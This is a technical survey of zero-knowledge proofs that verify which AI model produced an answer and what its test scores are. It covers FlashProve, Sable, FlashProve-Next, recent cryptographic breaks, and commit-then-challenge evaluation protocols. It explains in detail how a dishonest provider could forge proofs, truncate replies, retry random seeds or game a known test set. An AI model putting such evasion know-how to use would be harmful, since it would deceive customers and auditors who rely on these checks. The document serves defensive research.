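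Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that before FlashProve, only the open-source program VerInf had proved an inference by Llama 4 Maverick. On a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer from Nvidia, VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove a forward pass over 1,000 tokens. The proof was 93.6 gigabytes, and checking it took 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores, so a customer would have needed more time to check the proof than the company would have needed to produce it.

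### How FlashProve reduces the cost

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. On one H100, a GPU common in data centres, it processes about 110 tokens per second. Pogorelec reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, several thousand times the size of the text. Checking the proof takes about 17 seconds with 24 processor threads and about 21 seconds with one, so a customer gains little from a powerful machine.

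At 111 tokens per second, proving a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 9 GPU seconds. A company that handled a million such requests a day would need about 107 H100s just to prove them.

Maverick is a mixture of experts, so proving its answers takes less computation than its 400 billion weights suggest. Many of its layers contain 128 alternative sets of weights, called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to one of them. One additional expert processes every token. The 127 experts that the router doesn't choose perform no multiplications for that token, so FlashProve records only the experts that ran. Its proving work grows with the roughly 17 billion weights active for each token. FlashProve must also prove that the router chose correctly, because otherwise the company could send every token to whichever expert suited it. The proof hides which experts ran, because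 that choice would reveal something about the model's internals.

The total size still matters for memory. The machine needs about 290 gigabytes of main memory, where the prover keeps about 232 gigabytes of weights. The prover loads these into the GPU one segment at a time, so a GPU with 80 gigabytes can handle the model.

A mixture of experts does not automatically bring this kind of saving. Sable took 121.8 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens with Qwen3-32B, which uses all 32 billion of its weights for every token, and 84.7 seconds with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion. The second model uses about 90% fewer weights per token, but the proof took only 30% less time. Solberg estimates that FlashProve needs one-sixth to one-eleventh of the time per active weight and token that Sable needs on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

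FlashProve also takes less time per request when it proves many requests together. One request takes about 58 seconds, and a batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds, or just over 9 seconds each. The requests all use the same weights, so the prover can answer one shared set of random queries about the weight commitment instead of 24 separate sets. It also runs parts of the different proofs on the GPU at the same time. Batches larger than 24 add little speed. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists 17.41 tokens per second for single requests, 111.23 for batches of 24 and 123.31 for batches of 64, a size that Anthropic flags as unreliable on 80-gigabyte cards.

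Because the company creates the proofs after the answers, it can collect finished requests until it has 24 and prove them as a batch. Every token is already known by then, so each request needs only one pass. Proving each token as it is generated would lose both advantages.

Solberg puts the limit for a single commitment at 688,127 batches, after which the company has to commit to the weights again to keep them hidden. With 24 requests in each batch, that is about 16.5 million requests. A company that proved every request separately would reach the limit after 688,127 requests.

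Anthropic measured the proving overhead against vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, on eight H100s. The proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM needed to read the same requests, or about 9 GPU seconds per request compared with 0.13. At the heaviest load tested, when vLLM worked most efficiently, the proofs took about 94 times as much. Reading a text in one pass takes much less GPU time than writing it one token at a time, so the overhead would be smaller if most of the 1,024 tokens were part of the answer.

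### Which tokens a FlashProve proof covers

FlashProve's figure of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the 1,024-token window, including the prompt, so it is not the speed at which FlashProve verifies answers. In the main test, each proof showed only that the committed model gave the highest score to one output token, the one directly after the window. The calculation included the tokens in the window because that score depends on them, but the proof did not establish that the model wrote any of them.

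A 300-token answer would therefore need 300 such proofs, which would take about 45 minutes of GPU time at 9 seconds each.

FlashProve has another setting that checks every token of a stored reply in one proof. Anthropic's team found no measurable increase in proving time, because the calculation already produces scores at every position. The speed was 39.1 tokens per second, counting only the reply tokens that the proof checked. In this setting, however, a token doesn't need to have the highest score; it only has to meet a looser criterion, so a dishonest company has some freedom to alter the reply. Solberg adds that FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one. If the model wrote "delete the file only after making a backup" and the company sent just the first three words, the proof would still pass.

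One use Anthropic proposes depends on counting tokens correctly. Before releasing new code, a developer could prove that a certain model had spent at least a million tokens looking for security flaws in it and found none. At 39.1 checked tokens per second, the proofs would take about 7 GPU hours. But FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) at a time, while leading models accept hundreds of thousands or even millions, so the model could look only at short fragments of the code.

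FlashProve's other two limits concern how tokens are chosen and which version of the model is proved. It proves greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the highest-scoring token, whereas most services pick tokens partly at random. It also proves an integer model that Anthropic's team derived from a 4-bit version of the weights released by a third party. On two sets of text, this model's highest-scoring token differed from that of the 16-bit original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. In one of Anthropic's examples, the floating-point model's answer gives a cooking time of 7 minutes and the integer model's gives 8. If the company had served the floating-point version, a customer whose check failed could not tell whether someone had tampered with the answer or the two kinds of arithmetic had produced different results.

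Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress". The team has used the proof assistant Lean to prove the protocol secure, but has not done the same for the fast programs that implement it.

### Whole replies and random sampling in Sable

Solberg, of MoonMath.ai, released Sable in the same month. It defines an integer program that specifies how every number is rounded, how each token is chosen and when the answer ends, and it proves that the committed weights produce exactly the given reply. A single proof covers every generated token. It also shows that the reply ends with a special stop token or at an agreed maximum length, with no earlier stop token, so a company that cut the reply short would fail the check.

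Proving a random choice is harder than proving a greedy one, because the company might try many random numbers and keep the reply it liked best. In Sable, the customer sends a random 256-bit number with the request. A hash of this number, the weight commitment, the prompt and the settings gives a seed, and the seed determines all the later choices. For each possible token j with score zⱼ, the program computes a whole number

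pⱼ = round(4096 · e^(−(z_max − zⱼ)/T)),

where z_max is the highest score and T is the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common when it is higher. Suppose that there are three tokens and that these numbers are 4,096, 2,048 and 1,024, with a total of 7,168. The seed supplies a fraction between 0 and 1, say 0.6, and 0.6 × 7,168, rounded down, is 4,300. The first token covers the values from 0 to 4,095 and the second covers those from 4,096 to 6,143, so the program must choose the second.

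Rounding changes the model slightly. If a token is less than about 1/8,192 as likely as the top one, its number rounds to zero and the program can never choose it. The company can also still cheat by refusing to answer, waiting for the customer to try again with a new random number, and replying only when it likes the result. Solberg suggests that customers count how often this happens.

Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens, 16 times as many as FlashProve. Proving time grows faster than text length because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text 16 times as long involves about 256 times as many comparisons. On one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, Sable proved four separate texts of 4,096 tokens each with Qwen2.5-32B in 253 seconds. A single text of 16,384 tokens, the same total, took 398 seconds, and attention made up about half of the work.

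Proving one text of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents by Solberg's estimate, or about 16 dollars per million tokens. Sable's proving overhead was between 41 and 50 times, lower than FlashProve's, but the two ratios use different baselines. Solberg compared Sable with a program that runs Sable's own integer model, while Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM using 8-bit floating-point numbers.

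The integer versions of both Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Anthropic's team did not run such tests on its integer version of Maverick. A few unusual inputs push an intermediate value outside the range that Sable allows, and then even an honest company cannot produce a proof.

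The company in the running example could not use Sable in its present form, because the unmasked proofs would gradually reveal the weights. Anyone who checks a batch also needs every prompt and reply in it, so the company could not combine different customers' requests and keep them private, as it can with FlashProve. The proofs are also large, at 134.8 MiB (about 141 MB) for 4,096 tokens with Qwen2.5-32B, and take 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Solberg plans to shrink them by having the company run the check itself and send a short zero-knowledge proof that the check passed, but only parts of this system exist so far.

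For now, Sable suits models with public weights. When a customer rents such a model from a reseller, the weights don't need to be hidden, and the customer only wants to know that the reseller ran the model faithfully.

### Ordinary floating-point models in FlashProve-Next

Both Sable and FlashProve require the company to serve a special integer model if it wants every honest answer to pass. Song (2026) tries to remove this requirement in *FlashProve-Next*. Song is an independent researcher, and the system is separate from Anthropic's despite its name.

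The company runs its usual software, with floating-point numbers and random sampling, and the software records the inputs and outputs of each block of the calculation. After the answer is complete, the company commits to this record. A hash then selects some of the blocks and generated tokens to check. For each selected block, the proof recomputes the result from the recorded inputs and shows that the recorded output is within a published margin for rounding errors. Each check starts from recorded inputs, so small errors cannot build up from one layer to the next. In Song's tests on five models, about 1.85 million blocks of matrix products all stayed within their margins.

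The system prompt, any hidden reasoning, and details of the model's design, such as its number of layers, stay secret. The company commits in advance to its instructions and its rule for sampling tokens, and the proof shows that it followed them.

Checking only some of the blocks weakens the guarantee. If a share σ of the calculation is wrong, weighted by cost, then k random checks miss it with probability

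(1 − σ)ᵏ.

With σ at one half, 105 checks all miss the errors with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even if a dishonest company retried 2⁶⁴ times in private to get a favourable hash, its chance of escaping detection would be about 2⁻⁴¹. Song uses 315 checks, in three groups of 105. To catch errors in a tenth of the calculation with the same certainty, the company would need 2,073 checks, and each proof would take about 6.6 times as much work.

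At the default setting, a company could skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money change much more than this. A company that sends a request to a cheaper model gets nearly every block wrong, and one that quantises all its matrix products is also far above the threshold. Many of the customer's worries are about such shortcuts. But an attacker who inserts one malicious line into a long piece of code changes only a few tokens, and Song explicitly leaves such tampering outside the guarantee.

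Some larger savings could also go undetected. Song estimates that a company running Qwen3-4B on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens could skip between 34% and 55% of the computation by ignoring tokens that receive almost no attention. If the proof covered only the outputs, the results would change by no more than ordinary rounding errors. Recording one more number for each attention calculation lowers the range to between 19% and 37%.

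Partial checking has not yet made FlashProve-Next fast. For Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million weights, a lighter version with 153 checks took 450.2 seconds on a GPU. FlashProve proves a single request to Maverick, which has more than 25 times as many active weights, in about 58 seconds. Song has run FlashProve-Next on a model with 4 billion weights only in a reduced development setting, and a faster test with a 30-billion-weight model left the checked weights public. The proof that FlashProve-Next is zero-knowledge is also unfinished. Its clear advantage is for the customer, because a proof takes up 8 MiB and the program checks one of this size in about 10 milliseconds.

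### Attestable's unpublished method

In August 2026, the Israeli company Attestable announced a system that would combine several of these strengths if its reported figures are right. According to noze, it proved inferences by Google's Gemma 4 31B on one H100 at 53 tokens per second for a text of 16,000 tokens, and at 77 tokens per second for four texts of 4,000 tokens each. The proofs were 4.35 to 7.92 MiB in size and took 157 to 648 milliseconds to check. The system rounds the inputs of matrix products to 8-bit integers but keeps floating-point numbers for the other functions.

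The company calls these "alpha results". It did not publish the total proving time or the prover's memory requirements, or name the proof system. It claims 100 bits of security but does not give the field size or the number of random checks, so outsiders cannot confirm the claim. By 12 August it had released nothing that would let others repeat the measurements.

The speeds are plausible. Sable took 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens, or 41 tokens per second, on a model of about the same size. The size of Attestable's proofs stands out more. They are many times smaller than Sable's and quicker to check, even though the company describes them as zero-knowledge. A customer would need the missing security analysis before relying on them.

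### Comparing the figures

The table lists the systems that have figures for the text processed, proof size and checking time. Attestable's proving time is 16,384 tokens divided by its published speed.

| System | Model | Processor | Work measured | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Main shortcoming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | DGX Spark | 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours | 93.6 GB | 17.7 hours, 20 cores | Checking takes longer than proving |
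| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | H100 | 16,384 tokens | about 5 minutes | 4.35–7.92 MiB | 0.16–0.65 seconds | Method and code unpublished |
| FlashProve, single request | Llama 4 Maverick | H100 | 1,024 tokens, one of them checked | 58 seconds | 18.78 MB | 17 seconds, 24 threads | Short texts, no random sampling |
| FlashProve, batch of 24 | Llama 4 Maverick | H100 | 24 × 1,024 tokens, one checked in each request | 223 seconds | 18.78 MB per request | 17 seconds per request, 24 threads | Short texts, no random sampling |
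| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 134.8 MiB | 19 seconds, one core | Reveals weights over many proofs |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | RTX 6000D | 153 checks on one response | 450 seconds | 8 MiB | about 0.01 seconds | Tolerates errors in up to half of the work |

Researchers report proving time per token, per forward pass or per request, and the choice of unit can change the figure a thousandfold. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different way to verify inference, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one next token after a 1,024-token prompt. The same run works out to 17.4 tokens per second, or 0.06 seconds per token, if you count the prompt tokens too. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compared the first with Sable's 0.02 seconds per token would think FlashProve more than two thousand times slower.

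A forward pass may cover one new token or a whole conversation, so a time "per inference", such as zkLLM's 15 minutes, means little without the length of the text and the number of output tokens that the proof covers. The GPU time per request also depends on how many requests the company proves together. With FlashProve, it falls from 58 seconds to 9 in a batch of 24, but a customer may wait nearly four minutes for the batch's proof.

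Dividing the proving time by the number of tokens and the number of active weights removes some of these differences. By this measure, Solberg finds Sable 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, and about as fast as FlashProve when Sable proves models that use all their weights. FlashProve's time includes hiding the weights, which Sable leaves out, but FlashProve's texts are shorter and so require less attention computation. The GPUs also differ, and nobody has yet run the two systems on the same model and machine.

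## How far the cryptography can be trusted

A customer who checks one of these proofs could still accept a false answer from the company if someone solved the mathematical problem that protects the company's commitment, if the protocol's design contained an error, or if the customer's program left out a check that the protocol requires. Most known failures have been in code, but some of the mathematics has also been in doubt since the autumn of 2026.

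### Elliptic curves, hash functions and trusted setup

The Pedersen commitments in zkDL usually use points on an elliptic curve, a curve with a rule for combining two points into a third. They are secure as long as nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find k from g and gᵏ. If the company discovered that h = g₁², its commitment to a single weight S would be hʳ · g₁^S = g₁^(S + 2r). A weight of 5 with r = 10 and a weight of 7 with r = 9 would both give g₁²⁵, so the company could commit to 5 and later prove things about 7. A large quantum computer could find such relations with an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994.

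An attack of this kind would let someone forge proofs from then on, but it would not expose the weights in old commitments. Because r is random, every possible weight fits the commitment equally well, so no amount of computing power can pick out the right one. A proof that a customer checked before the attack existed would also remain trustworthy. Encrypted messages lack this protection, because an eavesdropper can store them today and read them once an attack appears.

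Some elliptic-curve proofs are only a few hundred bytes long. The shortest usually need a trusted setup, in which someone picks a secret number τ and publishes g^τ, g^(τ²) and so on. The company can use these values to commit to a polynomial f by computing g^(f(τ)) without learning τ. To prove that f(4) = 10, it shows that f(X) − 10 is divisible by X − 4. But the customer's check tests this only at X = τ, so anyone who knows τ can compute (f(τ) − y)/(τ − 4) for any false value y and pass the check.

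Whoever picked τ must therefore delete it. In practice, many people each contribute a secret factor of τ, and a forger would need all of the factors. If the company ran the setup alone, its proofs would be worthless to the customer because the company could forge them. A regulator could contribute a factor to prevent this.

Pedersen commitments need no such secret, because anyone can derive the group elements by hashing a public text. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) also describes a framework for proving inference without a trusted setup. Hash-based systems such as Sable have no secret to delete either. They require only that nobody can find two files with the same hash. Known quantum algorithms speed up that search so little that a longer hash makes up for it, so cryptographers call these systems post-quantum. Their drawback is the size of their proofs,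 which exceed 100 megabytes in Sable.

### What the Fiat–Shamir transform assumes

Cryptographers argue that the Fiat–Shamir transform is secure by treating the hash function that supplies the challenges as a random oracle, an imaginary box that returns a fresh random number for each new input. But a real hash function is a short public program that a dishonest company can study.

*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed that a standard layer-by-layer proof system can accept a false statement when a real hash function supplies the challenges. Earlier counterexamples used protocols built specifically to fail. The new one matters more for verifying AI models because zkLLMPoT and other proof systems for neural networks also work backwards through the layers.

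Bruce Schneier writes in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* that the circumstances are still highly contrived and that he does not expect practical attacks. The result depends on a specially designed computation, so a customer who accepts proofs only for a published, standard transformer program runs less risk than one who lets the company choose the program. But designers can no longer hope for one general proof that the Fiat-Shamir transform is safe, so they have to argue that it is safe for each protocol.

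### The Reed–Solomon conjectures

Hash-based commitments rely on a further piece of mathematics. When the company stretches its list of weights by evaluating a polynomial at extra points, it gets a codeword of a Reed–Solomon code. The rate ρ is the length of the original list divided by the length of the stretched one, so doubling the list gives ρ = 1/2. A dishonest company might commit to a list that is not a codeword. If the list differs from every codeword in at least a share δ of its positions, k random checks all miss the problem with probability at most

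(1 − δ)ᵏ.

This holds only if folding does not remove the list's errors. Each fold combines two shorter lists f and g into f + z·g for a random z, and a cheating company hopes for a z that makes the errors cancel. A proximity gap guarantees that such values are rare. Roughly, if enough of the combinations are close to codewords, then so are f and g (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025, *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*).

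The number of checks depends on how large δ can be before this guarantee fails. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) gives the established limit as the Johnson radius, 1 − √ρ. Researchers had conjectured that the guarantee holds almost to 1 − ρ, known as capacity, and some designers chose parameters that relied on this. If the conjecture were true, each check at ρ = 1/2 would miss with probability 0.5 instead of 0.71, and half as many checks would suffice. Each check adds list entries and hashes to the proof, so relying on the conjecture roughly halved that part of the proof.

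Several groups disproved the conjecture in late 2025. Diamond and Gruen's *On the Distribution of the Distances of Random Words* (2025) used codes whose rates shrink towards zero, whereas practical systems use fixed rates. Crites and Stewart's *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (2025) refuted a range of versions of the conjecture that underlie widely used commitment methods, including FRI and WHIR. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* counts a paper by Ben-Sasson and colleagues as a third disproof.

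*Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) gives a simple counterexample for codes over multiplicative subgroups of prime fields, which are common in practice because they make the stretching fast. The counterexample applies at distances below capacity by a small margin η, which is proportional to 1/log n for a stretched list of length n. At these distances, the number of lucky values of z grows exponentially with 1/η.

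These disproofs remove the argument for using so few checks, but they do not by themselves show how to forge a proof. A designer can go back to the Johnson radius, or make the unproven assumption that the guarantee holds up to some point safely short of capacity. The table gives the approximate number of checks needed to reduce the chance of a miss to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, using an example margin of 0.05.

| Largest δ assumed | Status | Checks at ρ = 1/2 | Checks at ρ = 1/4 |
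|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson radius, 1 − √ρ | Proved | 200 | 100 |
| 0.05 short of capacity | Open | 116 | 58 |
| Capacity, 1 − ρ | Disproved | 100 | 50 |

A company that wants to keep to 100 checks and rely only on proven results can stretch its list fourfold instead of twofold, which about doubles the work of stretching and hashing. It could also switch to a different code. *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs*, a paper from January 2026, gives a positive result for codes that bundle several values into each entry. Each check must then reveal a whole bundle, which offsets some of the saving.

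### The AI-found results of autumn 2026

Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a logical formula, and the hypothesis held that every algorithm for it needs time exponential in n. Anyone can write the search for two files with the same hash as a 3-SAT formula, so the refutation might seem to threaten every commitment.

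Whether the hypothesis holds matters little in practice. The formula for a modern hash function has tens of thousands of variables. An algorithm that took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps, for example, would contradict the hypothesis but still need about 2³²⁰⁰ steps for 50,000 variables. Hashing random files until two match takes only about 2¹²⁸ steps for a 256-bit hash, which is already infeasible. Security arguments for these proof systems also don't rely on the hypothesis. They assume that specific problems are hard, such as computing discrete logarithms or finding hash collisions.

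The announcements of December 2026 are more serious. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Because the mathematics itself is at fault, a software update that keeps the same method cannot remove the flaws. The companies did not name the affected methods, but they wrote that the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat.

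*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who infers from the NSA's wording that the common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed on the discovery and advises people to assume that it affects anything using elliptic curves or RSA, an older encryption method.

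*Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that on 6 December the foundation urged users of Tornado Cash to withdraw their money because today's computers can attack the cryptography behind it. Tornado Cash hides the source of cryptocurrency payments by using zero-knowledge proofs, which let users prove that they own a deposit without showing which one. Anyone who can forge a proof can therefore take other people's money. The proofs use an elliptic curve called BN254, which is also popular in other zkSNARKs. A company that could forge proofs on this curve could also forge a proof that its model gave an answer it never gave.

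The foundation considers ordinary Ethereum wallets safe, although they use another 256-bit curve. This is hard to reconcile with the broadest reading of Valsorda's inference, and the problem may not extend to every curve of that size. Proofs on BN254 are the only ones in this field with a public warning against them. The public evidence does not settle whether other curves, including those that Pedersen commitments use, are safe, and a cautious company would not build a new system on them.

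No one has announced a weakness in hash-based proofs. One of the NIST standards that the labs describe as unaffected, a signature scheme called SLH-DSA, is built entirely from hash functions, which is some indirect evidence that these proofs are secure. However, unlike commitments, SLH-DSA does not require that collisions be hard to find. Many proof systems also use newer hash functions that take less computation to prove and that the standard does not cover. Homomorphic encryption rests on lattice problems related to those behind two other NIST standards, so the undisclosed weaknesses probably do not affect it.

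A company that switches to a hash-based system has to commit to its weights again, and its old safety results refer to the old commitment. It can prove that both commitments contain the same weights, but this proof is reliable only while the old commitment is still binding. If the company waits until an attack on the old commitment is available, the laboratory must repeat the test.

### Errors in protocols and programs

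A protocol can be insecure even if the mathematics it is built on is sound. The cryptocurrency Zcash launched in 2016 with a zkSNARK from a published paper. Specialists had been reading that paper for years when Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, noticed in 2018 that the paper's trusted setup published some group elements that it should have kept secret. A cheating prover could use them to pass a check on a false statement and create counterfeit coins.

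Programmers also make mistakes when they turn a correct protocol into code. In 2022 the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed a class of flaws called Frozen Heart, in which programs carry out the Fiat–Shamir transform incorrectly and accept forged proofs. A typical mistake is to leave the public statement out of the hash. In the matrix example, the customer tests C at row 3 and column 5, where its value is 166. If those two numbers came from a hash that left out C, the company would know them before it chose C. It could then change the first row from (19, 22) to (24, 26) without changing the tested value, and the rest of the genuine proof would still pass. In 2023, Dao, Miller, Wright and Grubbs found 36 implementations with weak versions of the transform, across 12 proof systems.

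The most common flaw in the equations is a missing constraint. A proof system needs code that computes each value and, separately, equations that force the value to be correct. If a programmer forgets an equation, honest proofs still pass, so ordinary tests don't catch the mistake, but a dishonest prover can insert a false value. In the earlier example of 5 divided by 7, forgetting the limit on the quotient lets a false answer pass.

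Tornado Cash had a bug of this kind in 2019. The code for its hash function computed the output without constraining it, so a forger could claim any output and withdraw money that other people had deposited. The developers found the bug and used it to move the deposits to safety. In 2024, Chaliasos and colleagues classified 141 vulnerabilities in zkSNARK systems and found that missing constraints accounted for the great majority of those in the equations. A proof for a language model needs constraints on many kinds of rounding, division and table lookup, so its programmers have many opportunities to omit one.

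### Formal verification

Formal verification can rule out many such errors. Researchers write the protocol and its security theorems in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step of the proofs. Anthropic's team did this for the completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge of FlashProve. The theorems still depend on assumptions about the cryptography, so their guarantees to the customer would not hold if the hash function failed.

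Pogorelec describes FlashProve's two verifiers, one written in C++ for everyday use and a slower one written in Lean as a reference. Lean guarantees that the slow verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The two agreed on every test proof, but a forger would look for the kind of unusual proof that the tests left out. A customer with a lot at stake can run both verifiers.

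Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. People have to compare the Lean statements with the paper's claims themselves, and the team supplies an interactive viewer to help. The prover has not been formally verified. A bug in it cannot make a correct verifier accept a false answer, so the risk falls mainly on the company, whose weights could leak if, for instance, the prover used the same random mask twice.

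Succinct's system VEIL adds zero knowledge to hash-based proofs and increases proving time by about 3%. Its security depends on about 30 pages of new arguments. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes how the team had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 translate the main theorems into Lean and prove them. People spent one to two times as long on this as on writing the paper. Without AI, experts often need ten times as long as the writing took. The work exposed one real error, which made no difference in practice. The paper had called a protocol perfectly zero-knowledge, but it was only statistically zero-knowledge, which means that it could leak a negligible amount of information.

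Claude wrote the proofs largely on its own, and Lean rejected any that were wrong. The definitions took most of the human effort, because Lean cannot check whether a definition captures what its author meant. Claude sometimes reversed the order of "for every" and "there exists". In the definition of zero knowledge, one method of imitating the company's messages must work for every possible set of weights. If each set could have its own method, the method could contain the weights, and a proof that published them would count as zero-knowledge. Claude also defined cheating provers that lacked information a real attacker would have by that stage of the protocol, so a theorem about them would have shown security only against weaker attackers. Dalal recommends writing the definitions by hand and leaving only the proofs to the model.

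## Proving test scores and other properties of a hidden model

A proof of inference covers a single answer, but the laboratory in the running example wants to report how the company's model does on a whole test. The company can prove such a score by running the committed model on every question inside the proof and including the marking in the statement. Liang and colleagues write the claim as

v = L(f_θ(S)),

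where S is the set of questions, f_θ(S) is the model's output on them, L is the rule that turns this output into one number, and v is the score. The commitment, the questions, the rule and the score are public. The weights and the individual answers belong to the witness, so the laboratory learns the score without seeing how the model answered any one question. For a multiple-choice test, L compares each chosen letter with the answer key and counts the matches, which takes very little extra work.

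### The first verifiable evaluations

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first end-to-end demonstration for models of many types. Their toolkit, ezkl, translates a model from a common file format into equations and proves each answer separately. Every proof contains the same hash of the weights.

The company can publish these proofs as a bundle, and anyone can work out the score from it. But the bundle also reveals every answer. A competitor could train a copy of the model on the answers, and outsiders could calculate scores that the company didn't mean to publish but the public might welcome, such as a face recogniser's accuracy for each race and sex. To keep the answers private, the company generates one more proof, which checks all the others and reveals only the score. This takes more computation, and someone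 has to check that the marking code is right.

Some tests are much harder to mark inside a proof. HumanEval, a programming test, marks an answer by running the code the model wrote. A private version would have to prove that the model generated every token of the code in the right order, and then prove that the code was run correctly.

In 2024 the method worked only for tiny models. A proof for a network with 3,600 weights took 0.3 seconds, but proving one token from a transformer with 250,000 weights took 2,781 seconds and required a 219-gigabyte file of proving data. When it works in batches, FlashProve now needs about 9 GPU seconds for a 1,024-token request to Llama 4 Maverick, which has 1.6 million times as many weights as that transformer.

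### Commit-then-challenge in zkLLMPoT

A company that knows the questions in advance can train its model on the answers, and the proof of its excellent score will be perfectly valid. In October 2026, Liang and colleagues addressed this in zkLLMPoT by fixing the order of the steps:

1. The laboratory chooses the scoring rule L and the range of scores it will accept.
2. The company turns the model's architecture and L into a fixed set of equations and sends a commitment to its weights.
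3. The laboratory chooses the questions S and sends them.
4. The company runs the model, commits to the intermediate values and the score, and proves that the score is correct.
5. The laboratory checks the proof and accepts if the score lies in the range.

The company can no longer change the weights by the time it sees the questions. zkLLMPoT proves how the finished model performs, not how the company trained it, although the name refers to a "proof of training". The proving time therefore doesn't depend on the length of the training run.

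The default scoring rule is the loss on text that the laboratory chooses,

L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁, …, xᵢ),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text has two tokens to predict and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the loss is ln 2 + ln 8 = 2.77. That is 1.39 per token, which corresponds to a perplexity of e^1.39, or 4.

The same method supports other rules. For fairness, the company proves the difference between the model's losses on two sets of text, such as texts about two groups of people. Liang and colleagues take this measure from ZKAudit, a system that also proves how a model was trained. For memorisation, the laboratory picks one passage, and an unusually low loss suggests that it was in the training data. Switching rules adds little proving time, because the model's final output stage takes at most 1.5% of the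 total. A rule that needs a second set of text adds the work of running the model on it.

The company can prove the model's loss on refusals that the laboratory wrote, but a low loss does not prove that the model would refuse. For example, given a dangerous request, the model might assign a 45% probability to "I", the first word of the written refusal, and 50% to "Sure". The loss on "I" is only 0.8, but a model that always picks the most likely token will start with "Sure". To prove how often the model refuses, the company would have to prove that the model generated the answers and that they were marked correctly.

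On an A100, an older data-centre GPU, zkLLMPoT takes 41 to 59 seconds to generate a proof for 512 tokens with four models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds with a model of 13 billion. For the four smaller models, the proofs are 17 to 20 MiB, and committing to the weights, which is done once per model, takes another 138 to 206 seconds. Checking a proof takes less than half a second.

These times are sums of separate measurements. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations on tables of the right size filled with made-up numbers, and estimated some of the times from smaller runs. They did not time a complete proof for a trained model, which could take longer. The prototype uses Pedersen commitments on the elliptic curve BLS12-381, so the recent doubts about elliptic curves apply to it.

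### From the test set to new questions

The proof in zkLLMPoT guarantees the score on the questions in S, but the laboratory cares about S only as a guide to how the model will handle untested requests. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a company that knows even part of the test data before it commits can pass with a model that does badly on new data. They judged six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable to such attacks.

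Their security definition therefore refers to a distribution D of questions, such as a random draw from a large pool of dangerous requests. Say the laboratory wants a true error rate of at most t on D. The definition keeps the usual conditions of completeness, zero knowledge and a commitment that the company cannot change. It adds that a company whose model has a true error rate above t + 2δ must fail with high probability, however it cheats. The definition includes the margin δ because no finite test can distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 5.01%.

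Luck and colleagues prove that their commit-sample-prove protocol meets this definition. The company commits to the model, the laboratory draws n questions independently at random from D, and the company proves that the model's error rate on them is at most t + δ. The order is the same as in zkLLMPoT, but the questions must now be drawn at random, because the random draw connects the score to questions outside the test. If the laboratory picks its questions by hand, the score is still correct for those questions, but the statistics below do not apply.

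The number of questions follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent random results is likely to stray from its expected value. If the model's true accuracy on D is p and its accuracy on the n questions is v, then

P(|v − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

To know the accuracy within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, the laboratory sets ε = 0.05 and needs the right side to be at most 0.05. This gives n ≥ ln 40 / (2 × 0.05²) = 737.8, so 738 questions are enough. The number of questions does not depend on the size of the pool or of the model. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions, and a margin of 1 point takes 18,445.

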